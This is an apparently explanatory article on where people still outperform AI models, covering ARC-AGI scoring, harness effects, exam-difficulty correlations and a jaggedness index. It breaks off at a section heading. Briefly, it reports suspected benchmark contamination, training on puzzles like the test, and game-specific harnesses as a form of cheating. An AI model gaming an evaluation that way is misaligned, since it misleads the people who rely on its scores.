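ARC-AGI is the best record of people losing their lead over machines, because its makers have tested both for years. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version in 2019 with a paper that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. The foundation designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

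In ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply the same rule to a new grid. In a made-up example, the rule might be to turn every enclosed area yellow. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects and shapes, and each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle.

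Machines took years to catch up with people on these puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition score was 53.5%, from a method that keeps training a model during the test. Language models that answer without reasoning first continued to do poorly, however much text they had trained on. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which wrote out long reasoning before answering, did much better.

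The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grid, but a puzzle may combine several rules, and people need about 300 seconds for each one. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, and the foundation kept only those that at least two people had solved. In May 2025, o3 scored 53.0% on the first version and 3.0% on the second, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Fourteen months later, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

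The foundation doubts that models achieved all of this by reasoning about new puzzles. A company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, and the foundation believes something like this happened, whether on purpose or not. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours, yet used the correct ARC-AGI colour for each number in its reasoning. This shows that the model had seen ARC-AGI material before, but not how much that raised its score.

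### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, from March 2026, has 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover even the aim of the game. One game is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols.

To see how well people do, the foundation paid members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. Its paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. Ten people tried each game, typically for seven or eight minutes, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

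The foundation therefore says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that the average person can. If each person has a 30% chance of finishing a particular game, the chance that at least two out of ten will finish it is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.85

so a game that most people fail would usually be good enough to keep. Many of the games did better than the minimum, with six or more people finishing.

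A model's score also isn't the share of games that it finishes. For each level that it completes, the score is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number that a typical successful person took. Twice as many actions as the person gives 25%, ten times as many gives 1%, and an unfinished level gives zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a model that finishes the first two levels with twice the typical number of actions gets (1/15 + 2/15) × 0.25 = 5% for the game, although it has completed 40% of the levels.

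The Decoder, a technology news site, warned at the launch that people and machines were not on the same scale. The pseudonymous forum writer momom2 went further and called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had picked a measure that would produce that contrast. The criticism has some merit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's own logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. This estimate is believable, even though OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, because a person who finishes every level with one and a half times the typical number of actions would get only 44%.

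There was still a real gap between people and models when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Finishing the first level of a five-level game as efficiently as a typical person earns 6.7% for that game, so the models were making almost no progress. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If OpenAI's estimate is about right, that is above the average human tester, who got 48% on an easier set of games.

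### Why Astra has two scores

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same hidden games. The difference comes from the harness, the program that connects a model to a test. The harness passes each new screen to the model, sends the model's action to the game, and determines what the model can remember between moves.

OpenAI had looked into this in July, because it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve an old open problem in mathematics but not simple games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and once the record passed 175,000 characters the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the oldest material with a summary, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

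ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning and summarises long histories, as OpenAI's own products do. Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
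| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory improved Astra's score far more than extra reasoning did. Astra scored 34 points higher with its memory intact and no extra reasoning than with only its notes and maximum reasoning.

The right scores to compare for progress over time are 7.8% and 62.7%, since both come from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared 99.9% with 7.8%, which combined the effects of a better model and better memory. But 99.9% is probably the fairer score to compare with people's, because the people tested could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier.

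A harness can also amount to cheating. One that researchers built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. This is less of a worry with the Provider Adapter, which has no strategies for particular games. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games were used to train Astra, so part of its success may come from that training.

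The result surprised the foundation, which had expected even a model that could finish the games to need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96.0% of levels, and about half as many on average. But its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games, while a human tester cost about $13 per game before bonuses. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

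### Tasks on which models lead

Research mathematics is the most striking task on which models now lead. Astra solves all but about one of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, and OpenAI says the model has reached the test's ceiling. The human evidence is weaker than in the visual tests because it consists mainly of Epoch AI's time estimates. Astra's lead is also partly due to breadth, since each specialist covers only a small part of mathematics. A number theorist might solve the number theory problems in a few days but would struggle with most of the others.

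There is better human evidence for a much humbler task, predicting the next word of a text. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, compared people and models directly. In one experiment they counted how often each guessed exactly the right token. In the other they estimated perplexity, which is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token))

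for a text of N tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the predictor is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. People did worse in both experiments than even relatively small models such as GPT-3 Ada, which was already far from the best model at the time.

Predicting the next word in a text is different from talking or writing, which people do without effort. A speaker only has to produce some sensible next word, but the test requires the one that a particular author wrote. Training lowers the exponent in this formula, so the model is trained on exactly this task, which people almost never practise. The comparison therefore shows how people perform without training, and they might improve with practice.

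### What the remaining failures have in common

In most of the tasks where people still lead, the answer depends on many small details of an arrangement, and one mistake can make it wrong. Zhang and colleagues designed ActiveVision around this property. Twenty dots scattered over a picture form 190 pairs, each with its own distance and direction, so no short description contains everything a puzzle might require, but a person can look at the picture again.

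The errors fit this description. In ActiveVision's counting puzzles, models missed a larger share of the items as the true number grew. When they had to follow a path, they usually went wrong at the first or second step, and in 18 sets of runs no model followed any of these paths correctly to the end. Tools helped least with following paths. GPT-5.5 with tools solved one of the 25 path puzzles, and Claude Fable 5 solved ten.

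Ding and colleagues classified the failures of Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and attributed 57.1% of them to misreading the screen. Even in the kinds of puzzle where the model received a new screenshot after every action, misreading caused 85 of 129 failures. These numbers are rough because an AI model did much of the classifying. None of the failures came from clicking in the wrong place, which suggests that the models could carry out their chosen actions but misidentified what was on the screen.

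On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the human lead vanished within six months. Its designers wanted to test reasoning rather than perception, so the games are coarse grids, and a model receives each screen as text. Difficulty keeping exact track of many things at once describes the remaining failures better than a split between reasoning and vision does, because models recognise objects in photographs very well, and counting the zeros in a table doesn't require sharp eyesight. But this description is partly the testers' own theory, since Zhang and colleagues chose their tasks to test this ability.

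### Small groups and selected tasks

The human scores in these tests often come from very few people. ActiveVision and TuringSpace used three each, and all three in TuringSpace co-wrote the paper, though they hadn't built or reviewed the puzzles. *VISTA* (2026), a study of models in visual games, uses similar tests for comparison. One of them, GameWorld, had two players, both graduate students in computer science. BabyVision had 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and AI GameStore had 106 people from an online platform.

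Testing three people can show that a puzzle is solvable and that some people find it easy, but not that nearly everyone does. If one adult in five is bad at tracing ropes, the chance that a random group includes none of them is about 51% for three people (0.8³) and about 3% for 16. The people in these studies were also not chosen at random, and researchers who volunteer for visual puzzles are probably better at them than most people. These limitations could not account for a gap between 96.1% and 10.6% on the same puzzles. They do matter for TuringSpace, where a sample of ordinary website visitors might score well below 94.1%, quite close to Astra.

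The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. Apart from the economists' tasks, all these tests come from people who were looking for things that are easy for people and hard for machines, the kind of selection Narayanan warned about. Choosing questions because a model has failed them also exaggerates how hard they are. If a chatbot answers a question correctly half the time and a student submits it after seeing one failure, the same chatbot will get it right in about half of later attempts without having improved. The repeated runs in *Blind-Spots-Bench* show how much results can vary by chance. GLM-5.2, a model with public parameters, answered 73.8% of the text questions correctly on average, but got 84.3% right at least once in four attempts. The students also had no reason to submit the many simple questions that chatbots answered correctly, so the collection does not show how common such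 failures are in ordinary use.

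## How closely does machine difficulty follow human difficulty?

To learn how human and machine difficulty are generally related, researchers need tasks that were not selected for being hard for models, and separate measures of difficulty for people and machines. In most collections of such tasks, those that are harder for people also tend to be harder for machines, but there are a great many exceptions.

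Researchers usually measure the relation between human and machine difficulty with a rank correlation. This compares two rankings of the same tasks, such as one by how many people fail each task and one by how many models do. The correlation is +1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

When a study compares difficulty with difficulty, or performance with performance, a positive number means that people and machines agree. Agreement gives a negative number when a study compares human difficulty with machine accuracy, because accuracy should fall as tasks get harder. Two results below, −0.52 and +0.52, therefore both mean moderate agreement.

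### Exam questions

Exams provide some of the best data on human difficulty because many people have answered each question. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 language models four sets of exam questions. One set had 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, and more than 300 medical students had tried each one. The others were a set of English reading questions from Cambridge tests and two sets from the SAT, an American college admission test.

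To rank the questions by machine difficulty, they used the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Each language model gets an ability score and each question gets a difficulty score, chosen to best fit the record of right and wrong answers. If a model's ability score equals a question's difficulty score, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

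| Exam | Rank correlation with student difficulty | Questions that at least about 90% of models solved | The same, among the hardest third for students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

All four correlations are positive but weak. The medical result is partly due to a ceiling effect. Nearly every model solved the same three quarters of the questions, so the answers hardly show which of those are harder for models.

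The ceiling isn't the whole explanation, though. About 24% of the medical questions gave more than a few models trouble. If machine difficulty followed student difficulty closely, almost all of these would be among the hardest third for students. The actual share is

(1/3 × 29.6%) / 24.4% ≈ 40%

and a random third of the questions would have contained 33% of them.

When human and machine difficulty differ on these exams, the question is almost always harder for students than for models. Among the easiest third of questions for students, the share that most models failed was between 0% and 1.3%. Anyone who judged these models by their own difficulties with the exam would often have underestimated them, but would rarely have seen them fail an easy question. The mismatch is reversed for visual puzzles that people find easy and models fail, so its direction depends heavily on the kind of task.

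One way around the ceiling is to measure a model's uncertainty, which can vary even among questions it answers correctly. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports correlations between uncertainty and human difficulty of up to 0.29 on the medical licensing exam and up to 0.38 on an exam for physician assistants. Both figures come from the best model for each exam, so they are somewhat optimistic. Models did better when they judged which of two questions people would find harder, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.44. So a model can often predict that people will find a question hard even when it answers that question easily itself.

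Results from school tests are similar. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compares models with students on a national test in the United States and finds rather low correlations, few of them statistically significant. Some groups of questions were small, so the study could easily have missed a weak relation.

### Competition mathematics

The figure of −0.52 comes from mathematics. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 35 models answer 2,000 problems from DeepMath, a collection of hard problems. Each problem has a difficulty level that follows a scale from Art of Problem Solving, a website about competition mathematics. The models' average accuracy at each level tended to fall as the level rose.

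The levels are described as difficulty from a human perspective, but no one counted how many people fail these problems. According to *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, assigned the levels by following the website's guidelines. *Omni-MATH* (2024) describes a similar procedure for another collection. If the website rates a competition, its problems get that rating, and GPT-4o estimates the rest from those examples. Comparing other models' results with these levels therefore partly means comparing them with GPT-4o's estimates.

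The figure also rests on very few points. Li, Xu and colleagues report a second measure, Kendall's correlation, which takes every pair of levels and calculates

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs = −0.5111

This equals −23/45, which fits a test with ten levels, since ten levels form 45 pairs. If there were ten levels, accuracy would have been lower at the higher level in 34 pairs and higher in the other 11. With only ten points, a rank correlation at least as strong as −0.52 would occur about 13% of the time if the two orderings were unrelated.

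Comparing individual problems is more informative. The correlation between a problem's level and the share of models that failed it was 0.34, which is very unlikely to be chance with 2,000 problems. It is weaker than the correlation for level averages because averages hide how much problems at the same level differ. If someone picks two problems from different levels, the higher-level one will be harder for the models a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

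The narrow range of these problems probably lowers the correlation. Most adults would fail nearly all of them, so they cover only a small part of the scale of human difficulty. Suppose that human and machine difficulty have a correlation r over a wide range of tasks, that the relation is a straight line, and that the scatter around it is even. In a narrower collection, whose spread of human difficulty is u times as large, the correlation becomes

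r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

If the correlation r is 0.6 across the full range of problems and the collection has half the spread in difficulty, the correlation r′ within the collection is about 0.35. So the result for hard problems is compatible with much closer agreement across the full range, from primary school sums to olympiad problems.

But some machine difficulty seems to have little to do with human difficulty at any level. Li, Xu and colleagues trained a model to rewrite problems to make other models more likely to fail them, then picked out the rewrites that changed only the surface, such as the phrasing. Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 68.6% on problems that had been easy for models, and from 62.5% to 43.8% on hard ones. They assumed, but didn't test, that people would find both versions equally hard. Surface changes could include irrelevant details, which can mislead people too.

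### Indirect measures of human difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used far more models than any other study, between 4,354 and 5,870 for each of six sets of test questions. They took the models' results from a public leaderboard and used the Rasch model to rank the questions by difficulty. They then compared this ranking with the school grade a question was meant for, the length of the question and its answer, the number of reasoning steps, and experts' ratings, where these were available.

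Most of the correlations with machine difficulty were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems, followed by 0.49 for the number of steps in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. But the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 in MATH, and questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for machines in some other sets.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task difficult for language models differs from what people consider hard. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because none of their measures of human difficulty is a failure rate. A question with a long answer can be easy, and a question for older students may only need a fact that younger ones haven't learned yet. They also report that the human measures don't consistently agree. If two of these measures rank the same questions differently, machine difficulty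 can't match both.

Their machine ranking is better supported. They tested it on Qwen3 models, which had not been used to create the ranking, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. So much the same questions are hard for different models, even where the available measures of human difficulty are poor predictors of which ones.

### Between and within kinds of task

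The figure of +0.52 is a correlation between human performance and model performance. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gave people and nine language models the same text tasks in several languages. They had to sort texts into categories, rank search results by relevance, and rate how similar two sentences were. Across 19 combinations of task and language, models tended to do better where people did better. The correlation for individual models ranged from 0.30 to 0.57.

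The human scores are not very reliable. Two people did each English task and one did each of the others, and all were men aged 20 to 35 with experience in language technology. A low human score can also mean that the official answers are doubtful. On a task about naming the emotion in a text, people matched the official answers only 45.8% of the time and often disagreed with each other.

Mixing several kinds of task may also make the agreement look stronger than it is within each kind. El Assadi and colleagues tested 13 embedding models too, networks that turn texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. These did a fourth kind of task as well, grouping texts by topic. The best of them, jasper, had these scores for sorting texts into categories:

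| Language | People | Jasper |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 95.0 | 63.5 |
| Russian | 92.5 | 79.8 |
| Norwegian | 85.0 | 70.5 |
| English (average of four tasks) | 70.3 | 87.1 |

The rank correlation for n tasks is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a task's two ranks. Arabic is first for people and last for the model, English is the reverse, and the other two languages have the same rank in both columns. This gives

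1 − 6 × (9 + 0 + 0 + 9) / (4 × 15) = −0.8

Yet across all 14 scores that El Assadi and colleagues list for both people and this model, the correlation is +0.44. Much of that comes from the three scores for ranking search results, where people and the model both score around 90. Without those three, the correlation drops to +0.25. They also use a different formula from the other scores, so a 90 for ranking search results doesn't mean the same as a 90 for sorting texts. Four languages are far too few to establish a reverse relation, but they show how a positive correlation across a mix of tasks can hide the opposite pattern within one kind of task.

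Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, collected 890 results from studies in which language models marked schoolchildren's short answers to ten questions. He measured human difficulty by how closely expert markers agreed on each question. Human difficulty had no detectable effect on how well the models did, and some of the questions that people found easiest to mark were the hardest for models. Because the 890 results cover only ten questions, he could have missed a moderate relation between human and model difficulty.

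The difference between these two comparisons matters a lot to someone trying to predict a model's performance. Knowing that people find ranking search results easier than judging similarity may help that person predict which task a model will do better, but it doesn't mean they can predict which of two answers the model will mark correctly.

### Tasks that take people longer

The agreement is clearer for the other measure of human difficulty, the time a skilled person needs. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with receipts from several places. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both leading models in mid-2026, completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. None of the models compared completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, or any of the longer ones.

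Long tasks offer more chances to make a mistake, but this doesn't explain the numbers in the simplest way. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of tasks in a version of the original OSWorld, where the median task takes people about two minutes. The median task in the new version takes about 48 times as long. If every two minutes of human work carried the same independent risk of failure, the model's success rate would be

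0.835⁴⁸ ≈ 0.02%

but in its best configuration it was 20.6%. The two collections differ in other ways too, so this is only a rough comparison. Still, it suggests that success falls with human time much more slowly than it would if the risks simply accumulated.

The scoring also makes the fall look steeper. A task counts as complete only if the final result passes every check, and there are about 27 checks on average. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 earns 54.8% of the marks, and models' scores stay fairly high even on the longest tasks. Models therefore fail long tasks more often because they leave something wrong in the final result than because they make little progress.

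Human time also predicts failure better than success. These models were almost certain to fail a task that takes a person three hours, but they were also almost certain to fail most half-hour tasks. Some forecasts of AI progress extrapolate the length of task, measured in human time, that models can complete. *OSWorld 2.0* warns that such trends apply only partly to its tasks.

### The word "jagged"

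AI researchers often call this uneven match between human and machine difficulty "jagged". O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the word to a September 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven colleagues. Their report, on an experiment with knowledge workers, describes a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that seem about as difficult but that AI can't do.

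In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a post to describe how leading models could solve complex mathematical problems but fail at "very dumb" ones, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Mollick replied with a link to the paper, and Karpathy said he might have come across the word "jagged" there.

The two phrases differ slightly, because Dell'Acqua and his colleagues compared tasks that look equally hard, while Karpathy compared hard tasks with easy ones. Neither pattern requires human and machine difficulty to be negatively correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, examples of both are easy to find.

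### A jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on jaggedness. They work at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models in their example. They first express a model's score on each task in human standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around their average:

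z = (model's score − people's average) / people's standard deviation

A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person. They then clip extreme values, for instance by replacing everything above 3 with 3 and everything below −3 with −3, so that one enormous lead doesn't dominate the result. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped values:

J = √((1/N) × Σ(z − average z)²)

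where N is the number of tasks. A model that is equally far above people on everything, or equally far below, has an index of 0.

Their worked example uses two tests, the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 15 problems, and the coloured grids of ARC-AGI-1:

| | People's average | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
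| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two values:

Gemini 2.5 Pro: (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 ≈ 1.50

Gemini 3 Pro: (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91

Gemini 3 Pro is therefore less jagged on these two tests, because it improved much more on the grids than on the mathematics.

Morris and colleagues say that the example only illustrates the method, and two tasks can't show whether a model has become smoother in general. A third task could reverse the impression. For example, if Gemini 3 Pro were at −3 on some visual test, its index would rise from 0.91 to 2.19.

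The tests' maximum scores also affect the index. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have z-values of 2.50 and 1.57, giving an index of 0.47, so it would still count as slightly jagged even though nothing in either test was hard for it. Newer models are close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1, so a falling index on this pair would mostly show that the tests had become too easy.

Clipping can hide large improvements on tasks that almost everyone finds easy. In ActiveVision, the visual test with the tangled ropes, the three people's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. A model at 10.6% is about 48 standard deviations below their average, and a model at 90% is more than three below. After clipping, both count as −3, so the index would show no progress if a model went from failing nearly every puzzle to solving nine out of ten. Three people are too few for a reliable standard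 deviation, but the same problem will occur on any task where people's scores hardly differ.

### People as the yardstick

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric", because a model counts as jagged only if its strengths and weaknesses differ from people's, however uneven its abilities are. If we measured people against language models instead, people would look jagged, since they are far better at tracing ropes and far worse at predicting the next word of a text. So a high index shows only that a machine's abilities are organised differently from a person's, not that they are less orderly.

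Human difficulty is the right comparison when asking whether people can predict machines, because people make the predictions. It is less suitable for describing a machine in general. If no one can do a task, human scores have no spread, and a formula that divides by that spread is undefined. Some researchers have proposed rating tasks by the abilities they demand instead.

The index also depends on which people set the baseline. In the example, the mathematics baseline comes from people who are unusually good at the subject. Against average adults, both Gemini models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would rise to about 2.0 and 1.3. The set of tasks isn't fixed either. Morris and colleagues discuss lists that range from about ten cognitive abilities to some 14,000 occupational skills, and the choice of tasks can distort an index as easily as it can distort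 the correlations that Narayanan criticised.

The method compares models with a group because individual people are uneven too, so it doesn't show how jagged an ordinary person would be on the same scale. If people's scores on the two tests were normally distributed and uncorrelated, about one person in five would have an index at least as high as Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, and about one in 30 would reach Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5, which is more realistic for two tests of reasoning, those shares would fall to about one in 14 and one in 400.

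## Why do learned systems find different things hard?

If human difficulty is only a weak guide to machine difficulty, something else must make tasks hard for machines. Researchers have proposed several causes: the text a model learned to predict, the form in which it receives letters and pictures, the skills its makers rewarded, and patterns in the data that people don't notice. These causes can act together, so a single failure often fits more than one.

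### Predicting probable text

Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text, mostly using text from the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that this training should still affect how a model performs on quite different tasks. They predicted that a model would do better when the task is common in internet text and when the right answer is a probable piece of text. They tested this on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using shift ciphers among other tasks.

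A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. To decode "bjy" with a shift of 13, number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, subtract 13, and add 26 if the result is negative:

B: 1 − 13 + 26 = 14, which is O

J: 9 − 13 + 26 = 22, which is W

Y: 24 − 13 = 11, which is L

The correct answer is "owl", and the decoding method is the same whatever the word means. But when the word ended a sentence about building "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 decoded it as "own".

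McCoy and colleagues explain such errors with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the cipher text, and the second is how probable the answer is as ordinary English. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. A network that has learned the cipher imperfectly leaves some probability on near misses. Suppose that "owl" fits with a probability of 0.9 and "own" with 0.05, but that "own" is 1,000 times as likely to follow "a bridge of their". Then "own" wins by

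(0.05 × 1,000) / (0.9 × 1) ≈ 56 to 1

McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a network really does this calculation, only that its errors should have the pattern that the formula predicts.

To measure how the probability of a text affects accuracy, researchers took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site. They swapped some words for unlikely ones with the same number of letters and tokens, then shuffled most of the words to produce very improbable text. When the sentences were encoded by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary ones correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. It also counted a row of 30 letters correctly but gave 30 for a row of 29. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29, and in general GPT-4's counting accuracy was more closely related to how common the right number was than to how large it was.

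How common the task was mattered even more. People on the internet use shifts of 1, 3 and 13 far more often than the others. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13, but under 3% with each of the other 22, including 2% with a shift of 2. With a shift of 10, it often produced a famous quotation, such as the start of Hamlet's soliloquy, that had almost nothing to do with the cipher text.

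GPT-4 scored 80% when sorting into alphabetical order and 32% when sorting into reverse alphabetical order. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in text. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%, so reversing an order isn't hard in itself.

McCoy and colleagues did not test people, who share some of this weakness: a proofreader can easily misread "owl" as "own". But anyone who can decode a shift of 1 and a shift of 3 can surely decode a shift of 2. The models also had to answer at once, without working through the steps. This is a fair way to compare how hard two tasks are for a model, but it doesn't show the best the model can do.

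### After training for reasoning

OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to reason at length before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave it several of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). The model decoded 92% of the most probable texts and 47% of the least probable ones. Both scores are much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

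The effect of task rarity did shrink a lot. GPT-4 had scored 76% at joining the first letters of several words and 3% at joining the second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. However, o1 still used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. When sorting was made harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 was again clearly better at alphabetical order than at the reverse.

Writing out the steps probably helps because each step is a much more familiar task than the whole. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o decoded a text correctly after writing down what every letter stood for, but got an encoding wrong when it answered directly. Even so, with a shift of 12, it got at most 36% of natural texts and at most 20% of random ones exactly right. *CipherBank* (2025) tested later models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1,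 and found that they often got names wrong in some harder ciphers. Reliance on context would explain these errors, because context rarely reveals a name, but so could the names' unusual spellings.

None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026, which may well decode simple ciphers almost perfectly. If so, the effect would show up only on harder tasks or in the length of the reasoning.

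### Letters inside tokens

Before a language model receives text, a program cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. "Strawberry" might become "straw" and "berry", and then, say, 4,102 and 17,350. The number 17,350 doesn't show that "berry" contains two r's. A person can count the r's in "strawberry" by looking at the letters, but a model has to have learned how each token is spelled.

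Models do learn how their tokens are spelled, because plenty of text spells words out or discusses their spelling. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token, and it got 99.9% right. So models' failures at letter tasks can't simply be due to tokens hiding the letters. Models more likely struggle to use several spellings at once while also keeping count. If the model first writes the word as s, t, r, a, w and so on, each letter becomes a separate token and the task becomes counting the items in a list.

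Tokens also affect how well models count the items in a list. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how far 22 models could count before their answers became unreliable, using 11 combinations of items and separators. Typical limits ranged from 12 to 295 items among 16 of the models, which came from seven companies. The choice of model accounted for 72% of the variation across all 22, and how the list was written accounted for 9%.

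Among six models with public parameters, which were closer to one another in ability, the choice of model accounted for 38.5% and how the list was written for 29.8%. Putting spaces between the items halved the number of tokens per item, and all six models then could not count as far. Few people would expect from their own experience that changing the separator would make counting much harder.

### Seeing a picture once

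Models that accept pictures usually cut them into small squares, and a network turns each square into a list of numbers. This typically happens once, before the model starts to reason. The network often doesn't receive the question, so it can't keep extra detail in the parts of the picture that matter for the question. The model then reasons mostly in words, which can't record every crossing of a tangled rope. A person can look at the rope again.

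This could limit a model because the encoding may have permanently lost a detail, or because the model may not use a detail that the encoding kept. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can, in principle, draw on different parts of the encoded picture as it reasons. They therefore treat whether models look again as a question about behaviour, which can't be answered from the design alone.

Their results fit both possibilities. Claude Fable 5 did no better when its reasoning effort was raised until each puzzle cost 31 times as much, and the models missed between 73% and 100% of real differences between two panels. But the small model that Ding and colleagues trained for TuringSpace improved a lot with practice. Practice could hardly have helped that much if cutting a picture into squares always destroyed the necessary details.

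Agents that write code can look at a picture again by cropping part of it, enlarging it and loading it as a new image. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, they called up images 18 to 26 times per puzzle on average. They scored 43–66% on tasks about matching shapes and spotting differences, but none solved any puzzles that involved counting tangled loops. In one maze, an agent's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor, and the agent accepted the resulting path even though it had an image showing the path running through the hedge. Looking again isn't enough if the model can't recognise mistakes in what it sees.

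### Skills that a program can check

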